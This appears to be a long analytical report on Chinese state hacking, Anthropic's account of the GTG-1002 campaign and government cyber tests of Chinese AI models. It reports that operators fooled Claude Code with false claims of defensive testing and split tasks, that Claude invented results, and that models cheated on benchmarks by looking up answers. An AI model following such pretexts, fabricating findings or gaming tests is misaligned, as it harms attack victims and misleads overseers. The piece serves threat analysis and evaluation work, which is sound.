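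A case from December 2018 is better evidence of a breach. Prosecutors charged two men from APT10, a group that had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, used them to reach clients in at least a dozen countries, and continued into 2018. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the men worked with China's Ministry of State Security, that their victims included banks, carmakers, mining companies and biotechnology firms, and that this violated the 2015 commitment. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said it also broke a promise China had made to Britain in 2015 and a pledge by the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

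As evidence of the hackers' purpose, Rosenstein argued that many victims worked in industries that China had singled out in its plan "Made in China 2025". The plan covers ten broad areas of advanced manufacturing, so many large technology companies would match it by chance. China denied the charges, and no court has tested them. Still, a mining company has few military secrets, and Chinese state hackers were probably stealing for commercial gain again by 2018, if they had ever fully stopped.

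That November, Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) described a "resurgence" over the previous year, in USTR's paraphrase, which implies an earlier lull. Rosenstein described a "continued practice". The counts support Joyce on the overall volume, but the APT10 case suggests that some groups had continued throughout.

### Volt Typhoon

The theft clause did not apply to the intrusions that most worried US officials in the 2020s. In May 2023 Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand described a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group had been breaking into infrastructure organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases, since mid-2021. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was developing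 the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further, saying with high confidence that the hackers were prepositioning themselves to move later from office networks to the equipment that runs physical systems and disrupt it. They based this on the hackers' targets and behaviour, which did not look like ordinary espionage.

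A telephone company carries officials' conversations and a defence contractor has weapon designs, but a town's waterworks has little that a foreign intelligence service needs. Each month inside its network also risks discovery. Hackers who keep returning to check that their access still works, and who take almost nothing, probably want the access for another purpose. This behaviour is much more likely if they are preparing for sabotage than if they are collecting secrets, so by the rule for updating odds it is strong evidence of planned sabotage.

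Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, is a useful comparison. SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China* describes how the group broke into American telecommunications companies and compromised officials' calls and text messages. Those calls and messages have obvious intelligence value, so the operation is explained well enough by espionage, which the 2015 agreement did not forbid. The hackers might also have been able to disrupt the telephone networks, but their presence there is much weaker evidence that they meant to.

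Other explanations for Volt Typhoon's intrusions might account for a few of the victims, but they fit poorly with years of quiet access across so many kinds of infrastructure. One is that hackers use a small utility's computers to disguise attacks on someone else or to reach a more valuable network. Another is that analysts underestimate how much a military planner would like to know about a port or a power grid.

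A more important limit is that the evidence does not show that anyone in China has decided to disrupt American infrastructure. It supports the judgement that China wants to be able to do so, presumably in a war over Taiwan, but armed forces make plans for wars that their leaders hope to avoid. China would have a clear military reason to use this ability, because attacks on services such as water, food delivery and health care could hamper an American military response, according to *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says* (Demarest, 2024). The group had not caused any disruption by April 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). This is weak evidence of China's intentions, since an attacker saving its access for a war would also have waited.

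### The meeting in Geneva

Chinese officials publicly blamed Volt Typhoon on criminals or accused Washington of inventing the case. In April 2025, however, The Wall Street Journal reported on a secret meeting they had held with the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva the previous December. According to the summary of that report in Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek reports that they concluded China meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

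The many outlets that repeated the story all relied on one newspaper and its anonymous sources, and no transcript is public. An admission is usually better evidence than a denial, because an innocent government has little reason to make one. This is less true here, because if Beijing wanted to deter Washington, it would gain from letting the Americans believe it had more access to their infrastructure than it did. The remarks strengthen the case that the Chinese government was behind Volt Typhoon, but they are weak evidence of how much damage the hackers could do.

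### The position in 2026

American authorities have repeatedly broken up the networks of hijacked devices that Chinese hackers use to hide their location. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of American routers. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group then built a new network. DiMolfetta's sources say the hackers affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) describes the new network, known as Silent Train, as a rapidly changing series of hijacked devices that the group used to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks. Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that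 in August 2026 the authorities also disrupted a years-long Chinese campaign against federal agencies and important industries.

Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, that American deterrence efforts have not changed China's behaviour and that takedowns have not meaningfully reduced its capacity. The US intelligence agencies are more guarded in public. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complain that the agencies hedge about specific ongoing operations in their annual threat assessment.

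Ferren and colleagues also warn that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This could make prepositioning harder to recognise. An intrusion at a waterworks suggests planned sabotage because access takes effort to gain and keep, so nobody would bother without a reason. If AI agents can break into thousands of networks and maintain access with little effort, a spy agency might collect it everywhere just in case, and an intrusion at a waterworks would be weaker evidence of intent.

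### Did the agreement fail?

The APT10 case is better evidence than Volt Typhoon that China broke its 2015 promise. Volt Typhoon is often cited as proof that China does not keep its word on hacking, but the agreement did not cover what Volt Typhoon did. The narrow promise was easy for Obama to offer because it covered only a practice that the United States said it did not engage in. A ban on all hacking would have required both countries to give up cyber espionage, and nobody knows whether either would have complied.

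The record shows more clearly that defining the offence by its purpose was a mistake. An agreement that put targets such as hospitals and water systems off limits would let an accuser prove a violation without knowing what the hacker wanted. The accuser would still have to identify the hacker, and both governments would have to give up any access they already had to those targets.

Measurement by outsiders worked better here than it has for biological weapons. American investigators could examine the victims' networks without Beijing's permission, and they detected a large change within two years. But they could not determine who had ordered an intrusion or which company profited from it, and the two governments had not agreed on anyone to settle disputes about compliance. In 2018 even American agencies disagreed about whether China was complying.

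The evidence is mixed on whether the agreement lacked a lasting penalty. Chinese hacking fell most sharply when sanctions looked imminent, and the threat of sanctions faded after the summit. By 2018 prosecutors were charging hackers who were out of their reach. A FireEye analyst predicted in Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018) that an indictment "might pause operations, but probably won't stop them". The administration had planned sanctions on Chinese companies that benefited from the hacking but held off to protect trade talks, according to *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a press report reposted by Miller Politics.

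Yet the tariffs of 2018 were a far heavier penalty than the sanctions Obama had threatened. The United States had imposed them over investment rules and technology licensing as well as hacking, so China could not expect to have them lifted just by stopping the hacking. The trade conflict may even have made the theft worse by leaving China with less goodwill to protect. A penalty tied only to the 2015 promise might have worked better, but the shelved sanctions suggest that it would be hard to keep in place when the United States also wants something else from China.

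## Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign

The investigators who counted Chinese intrusions after 2015 relied on evidence from victims' networks, which showed what hackers had done but not how they had organised the work. A developer whose model the hackers use can see the instructions they give it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes a spying operation that the company's model Claude mostly carried out. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

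### What Anthropic detected

Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts as it found them. The operators, whom it calls GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It alerted the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the affected organisations.

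The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They falsely told it that it was testing defences for legitimate security firms, and they gave it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and decided when to go from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

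The percentage depends on what one counts, and Anthropic did not explain its calculation in detail. In one of its two examples with times, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the short reviews went with the short runs, people supplied only about 3% to 5% of the working time here, well below Anthropic's figure of 10% to 20% of "total effort" for the whole campaign. Both figures are good evidence that the operators needed little human labor, but they don't measure how much people's decisions mattered, since important decisions such as choosing a target take little time.

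Anthropic's best evidence of automation is the speed. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests at several per second, faster than anyone could type. But these figures don't show how long the operators kept up this pace, since 5,000 requests at three per second would take less than half an hour.

Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the software was ordinary open-source code for security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts considered the volume of work and the way the operators had organised it new, but not the tools.

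### What the company did not publish

A security company that exposes a hacking group usually publishes indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses and file fingerprints the hackers left behind. Mandiant released more than 3,000 when it accused Unit 61398 in 2013. Anthropic's November report contained none. Anthropic also did not name any victims, say when the operation had begun, or describe the evidence that pointed to China.

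The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that the report lacked indicators. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools, so the report gave defenders little to do. The omission also matters for attribution, because other companies could have used indicators to search their own records for the same addresses and compare the operation with Chinese groups they already knew.

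In the full report, Anthropic states as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company as having "high confidence" in this. Readers cannot check this because they have not seen the evidence. Some of the published details are consistent with a state operation. The targets would interest an intelligence service, and the operators apparently handed their access to other teams for longer operations, which suggests a sizeable organisation. But a private contractor or a group that sells access might do the same, and none of these details points to China in particular.

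Anthropic may well have had better evidence than it published. A developer can often see payment details, connection records, working hours and the language of the instructions. It has reason to keep these private, because operators who learn how it recognised them can hide better next time. Ten months later, Anthropic called the same operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than its original statement, though this may only be looser wording.

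Other critics pointed to the company's interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. More broadly, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers need enormous sums to train their models, and that announcing how dangerous those models are can help attract attention and money. WDBO noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its next large threat report in September 2026.

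This is a good reason to discount phrases such as "fundamental shift", but a weaker reason to doubt that the operation took place. Anthropic described its model's errors and admitted that strangers had fooled the model and used it to break into other organisations, which is awkward for a company that markets itself as safety-focused. It had also informed the authorities and some of the targets, who could have contradicted an invented story, although victims of espionage often prefer to say nothing.

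*美财长发癫* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports the Foreign Ministry's standard answer to hacking allegations. The ministry says China opposes hacking, acts against it under the law, and objects even more to false information spread for political purposes. It also calls for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. Like other denials, this answer does little to establish who ran GTG-1002.

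Anthropic addressed part of the criticism in September 2026 by publishing indicators for a Russian espionage operation and several criminal ones. The public still has to rely mainly on the company's word about the 2025 operation.

### Misuse that developers cannot see

Developers cannot see what hackers do with downloaded models, so threat reports cover only some cases, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated operators may choose open models, or another company's models, to avoid being watched.

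The largest published collection shows that selection can have several layers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only people who used Claude, were caught, and left enough detail about what they had done for Anthropic to match it to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

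According to Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of these accounts (about 560) used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5% (about 54) used it to help them spread through a network they had already entered. These figures cover only what Anthropic caught. If experienced hackers do the work of spreading through networks on their own machines, the true share for that use could be much higher.

The selection makes the number of states and groups that use AI look smaller than it is. Some misuse is hard to trace even on a developer's own servers. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners, and state hackers can use the same method.

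A developer might also err in the other direction by mistaking a security tester or a student for a spy, which would inflate the count of state operators.

Trends in the number of reported groups are especially easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 state groups use AI for hacking, 60 of them through American developers' services, and that the developers catch and report half of those 60, or 30 groups. Some groups then switch to downloaded models because of the bans, and new groups start out with them. A year later 120 groups use AI, but only 30 use the developers' services, so the developers, still catching half, report 15. The published count has halved, although actual use has grown by a fifth. A rising count can also mislead, because a company may simply have hired more investigators.

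Investigators working for the victims, by contrast, can examine an intrusion whatever tools the hackers used, but they can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote a command. The best evidence comes from cases that both they and an AI company have investigated. Google is unusually well placed to do both kinds of investigation because it runs an AI service and a large security business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and of other companies' tools.

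### Routine uses and new ones

State hackers were using language models well before 2025. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) cites Microsoft's 2024 finding that a Russian military intelligence unit, which the company calls Forest Blizzard, had used language models to read up on satellite communications and radar imaging and to write small programs. An office worker might use a chatbot in much the same way.

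Most of the state activity that OpenAI and Google described over the following two years was similar. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI reported in October 2025 that operators were adding AI to the tools they already had. Russian-language groups tried to improve their malware, Korean-language operators worked on systems for controlling malware, and users with alleged links to China wrote deceptive emails and corrected code meant for targets that included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025).

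In February 2026, Google reported on the last quarter of 2025 and named groups that security companies have followed for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the Iranian group APT42 used AI to look for official email addresses. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* adds that the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher to get automated analysis from Gemini. GTG-1002 had used a similar pretext with Claude. Google also found North Korean use of AI, but no breakthrough that would change the overall threat.

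In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first malicious program it had found that called on an AI model while running. Such programs can get new code from the model during an attack, so defenders cannot rely as much on recognising code they have seen before. However, a copy recovered from a victim may show investigators which model the program contacted.

The second was the use of agents to run whole stages of an operation. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the methods it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of hacker it investigated, partly because anyone could now download software that reproduced much of them. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes the company describing these people as often "overseers rather than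 hands-on operators". Google's analysts separately reached a similar conclusion. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and states were using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that hackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

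Anthropic's September report describes a Russian operation whose agents rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it. The hackers took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. They used AI at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

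Even so, Anthropic found that AI had changed the economics of the attacks, and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers relied on stolen passwords, deceptive emails and equipment running outdated software. A partial exception was a Chinese-speaking group that had AI agents search security products around the clock for unknown flaws. One of these searches turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, which would normally take a team of specialists.

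Some cases in these reports are easy to miscount as cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has a chapter on what it calls China's "Cyber Special Operations", but lists it among covert influence operations, which spread propaganda rather than breaking into computers. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to criticise the United States belong in the same category. They are evidence that someone uses AI for propaganda, but an analyst can learn very little about hacking from them.

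### The French supermarkets

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers tampered with internet-connected refrigeration controls at about 700 French supermarkets and other shops. The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026) reports heavy losses of food and fires in at least 15 cases. On 9 November, France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot based the accusation on similarities between the attack and those of a group affiliated with the Guard. Iran denied the accusation.

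Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, "That was a Chinese model." He added that Chinese models were dangerous because they had no guardrails, according to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent spoke of 150 grocery stores, far fewer than the French total. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 20 November he again said hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, while arguing that American laboratories had to stay ahead.

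Bessent published no technical evidence either time. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that nobody had independently substantiated his claim about France. In Yin, the Chinese professor Hu Qimu questions the basis of the allegation and asks for objective evidence. The newspaper that ran his comments has an obvious interest in the matter, but his request is reasonable.

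Bessent claimed that Iran carried out the attack, that its hackers used AI, and that the AI was Chinese. The French attribution supports only the first claim. A refrigeration controller records the commands it receives, but investigators could not tell from those commands which model, if any, had helped write the attack. They would need evidence from the attackers' side, such as a seized computer, an intercepted conversation, or malicious software that contacts a model by name. American intelligence may have such evidence, but Bessent did not say so.

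An earlier case better supports his more general claim that Chinese models are used in cyberattacks. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for it to run on infected machines. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, also called Forest Blizzard. In this case, the model's name was in the code. Google later reported the same software in its own research.

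In that case, Russian hackers attacked Ukraine with a Chinese model they accessed through Hugging Face, an American company's website. Nothing suggests that Beijing knew. If Bessent is right about the supermarkets, Beijing probably didn't know about Iran's use of a Chinese model either, since a government doesn't need permission to use a model that anyone can download. An attack with a Chinese model is evidence about what the model can do and who has access to it, but by itself it is almost no evidence of Chinese intent.

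Hackers also combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding operators who appeared to use several models, and the 2026 edition gave a Chinese influence operator as an example. A group might use an American model for difficult programming and a downloaded one for requests that the American model would refuse. It would then be misleading to attribute the attack to either model alone.

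### Access, use and attribution

An analyst can now safely assume that any state with competent hackers has a useful AI model. Google has found hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Gemini, and Anthropic and OpenAI have found suspected state operators on their own services. The three companies are competitors, and they reported broadly similar behaviour. Their restrictions on where they offer their models evidently did not keep these operators out. States can also use open-weight models, and government tests have found some Chinese ones capable of serious cyber tasks.

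All four states' hackers have almost certainly used AI for research, deceptive messages and programming. The evidence that some state operators now let agents run large parts of an intrusion is newer and comes from fewer companies. In November 2025 the only evidence was one developer's account of one operation. A year later there was a second detailed case, the Russian one, and Google had separately found the same trend, so this judgement now deserves considerably more confidence than when Anthropic first made it.

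Attribution varies from case to case.

| Operators | What AI did | Public evidence of a state link |
|---|---|---|
| APT42 and APT31 | Helped with research and analysis | Security companies have tracked both groups for years |
| APT28 | Wrote commands during an attack | Software from victims, which CERT-UA linked to a known group |
| Russian operation of 2026 | Helped at every stage | Targets, indicators, and a match with public reporting on a known group |
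| GTG-1002 | Did most of the tactical work | Anthropic's statement, and targets that fit espionage |
| Chinese-speaking group of 2026 | Searched for unknown flaws and ran intrusions | None that names a sponsor |

Of the cases Anthropic discovered, the Russian operation has the strongest evidence, because outsiders had seen part of it. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malicious software, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to Claude, and Microsoft could describe the attacks, so each account helps check the other.

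The Chinese-speaking group shows why a campaign's targets are weak proof of state sponsorship, which is a reason for caution about cases like GTG-1002. The group targeted about fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and collected American military documents. An analyst who knew only this might have called it state-sponsored with some confidence. But Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. The group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic named no state sponsor. The students may have worked for a contractor, hoped to sell what they found, or been building a reputation.

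GTG-1002 was probably Chinese and state-sponsored, because Anthropic had access to far better evidence than it published and had little to gain from naming the wrong country. Anthropic expressed high confidence in this attribution, but an outsider should have only low or moderate confidence in it.

Analysts know much less about how much AI adds to what states could already do. Midnight Blizzard, the group that public reporting connects to the Russian operation, broke into several American government departments in 2020 without any such model. Anthropic tries to measure the difference AI makes in speed, scale and depth, but it has no similar team working without AI to compare against. The gain could be larger for smaller states, as with biology, because they start with fewer skilled hackers.

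## Government tests of Chinese AI models

Threat reports depend on someone misusing a model and getting caught. Governments can also test models directly, and they don't need the developer's permission if the model is open-weight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Since September 2025 the two have published results for models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models).

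### How a hacking benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to several models to compare their scores. Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark, has 40 tasks from past "capture the flag" competitions for human hackers. Each task requires breaking into a vulnerable system or searching through files to find a secret string of characters, called the flag. The model gets a description of the task and a computer on which it can run commands, and it passes if it submits the right flag.

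A score of 40% means that the model found 16 of the 40 flags, possibly as an average over several runs. It does not mean that the model could break into 40% of real networks, because competition organisers make sure there is a flaw to find and nobody tries to throw the competitor out. CVE-Bench is somewhat closer to a real attack because its flaws come from real software. The model has to exploit a known flaw to cause a particular effect on a test server, such as creating a file.

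Models sometimes pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure. When CAISI searched its logs in 2025, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer or a walkthrough online. On CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw. Every model that CAISI named as cheating successfully on these two benchmarks was American, so cheating may have slightly inflated the American lead, but it cannot explain most of that lead. Three Cybench tasks are worth 7.5 points, and GPT-5 scored 33.5 points more than the best Chinese models that CAISI tested that year.

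A benchmark also stops being useful when the best models come close to a perfect score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this hid a large difference between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early comparisons. The institutes have since added harder tests. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and gives partial credit for how much control a model gains. UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

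To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should solve it half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it gave 1,260 points to GPT-5.5 and 800 to DeepSeek V4 Pro across all subjects. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI also expresses such gaps in months, by estimating how long ago the best American models were at the Chinese model's level.

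### Results from September 2025 to December 2026

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the performance gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. It also reported on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse.

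| Published | Chinese model | Its cyber results | Best American results in the comparison | Its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two R1 models | Behind on almost every benchmark | Over 20% more cyber tasks solved | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests (US models: 8%) |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench 40%, CVE-Bench 50.5% | 73.5% (GPT-5), 66.7% (Opus 4) | No results |
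| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond 32% | 71% (GPT-5.5) | No results |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench 21.4%, CTF-Archive-Diamond 39.3% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview), 70.5% (GPT-5.5) | Refused most openly malicious requests but no exploit-writing tasks |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench 32%, 17 of 32 steps on a range | 28.5 steps (unnamed models) | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |
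| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Completed a small range in 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 (Mythos 5) | Refused nothing |

In December 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models had the same Cybench score, but Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. CAISI's published logs for CVE-Bench cover only 15 tasks, so that lead may amount to about two tasks.

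On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them were private, so the model could not have learned their answers in training. However, that figure covers all the subjects tested. Only one of the nine benchmarks tested hacking, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

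CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an American model four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it, which look like ordinary security research. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Filters that react mainly to malicious wording do little to stop a hacker who knows how to phrase a request, as the operators of GTG-1002 did when they told Claude they were testing defences.

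UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 23 July, tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it and shortly before anyone could download it. The most serious result on ExploitBench is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 did this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did it on 20 on average. The assessment also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

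The South China Morning Post article on this assessment, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), gives Kimi K3 an "overall score" of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. The 32.2% is its score on ExploitBench alone, and the institutes cautioned that an estimate of overall ability based on one benchmark has a wide margin of error.

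For these comparisons, the institutes switched off the outer filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public cannot use those versions. For a hacker choosing between an American model with its filters on and a Chinese one that rarely refuses, the gap in usefulness may be much smaller than the gap in scores, and the Chinese model may be more useful for some tasks.

### Why the surrounding software changes a score

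A language model only produces text, so testing its hacking ability requires agent software that runs the model's commands, returns the results, keeps track of earlier steps and decides when to stop. CAISI gives every model the same basic agent and limits how much text each may read and write, so that differences in score come from the models. But some models may work better with other software, and the wording of instructions can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

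Scores can also change between tests of the same model. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench on 8 July, but the model scored 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is small but equal to about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that its tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because the testers did not tune their software to them. It adds that when a model gets stuck halfway through a range, the testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. Better software might fix the second problem. A state with good engineers could build it, as GTG-1002's operators did for Claude, so these scores are closer to a minimum for what a state could achieve with these models.

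Price matters too, because an attacker can make many attempts. UK AISI estimated that one long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, though, the first failures might alert the defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered the models of early 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

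### Did Chinese models reach the expected level in 2026?

In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model had completed its simulated attack on a company. The best had got through more than half, at about £65 per attempt. American models soon went further. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges.

UK AISI's July study gave the clearest basis for expecting the same of Chinese models. It found that the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI had tested two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April. If the gap held, open-weight models would match them between August and November. UK AISI warned that its results could not predict this, because those two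 models were unusually large jumps.

Chinese developers roughly kept to this schedule. After Kimi K3's single success in July, the security firm Irregular tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made it available to download in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with an American model from June on new ranges with stronger defences.

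Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results therefore support describing the two models as comparable.

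American developers are still ahead. The headline compares Kimi with a model from June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed UK AISI's hardest range, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 did. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

So Chinese models reached the level of unaided attack that UK AISI's July estimate implied for 2026. They can sometimes get through a small, poorly defended network without a person directing each step. But the testers chose the target and, on The Last Ones, gave the model initial access to the network. The ranges had no human defenders, and UK AISI says its December results do not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. These missing defences matter less for targets with weak security, such as many small utilities and town governments.

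### The "12 times" figure

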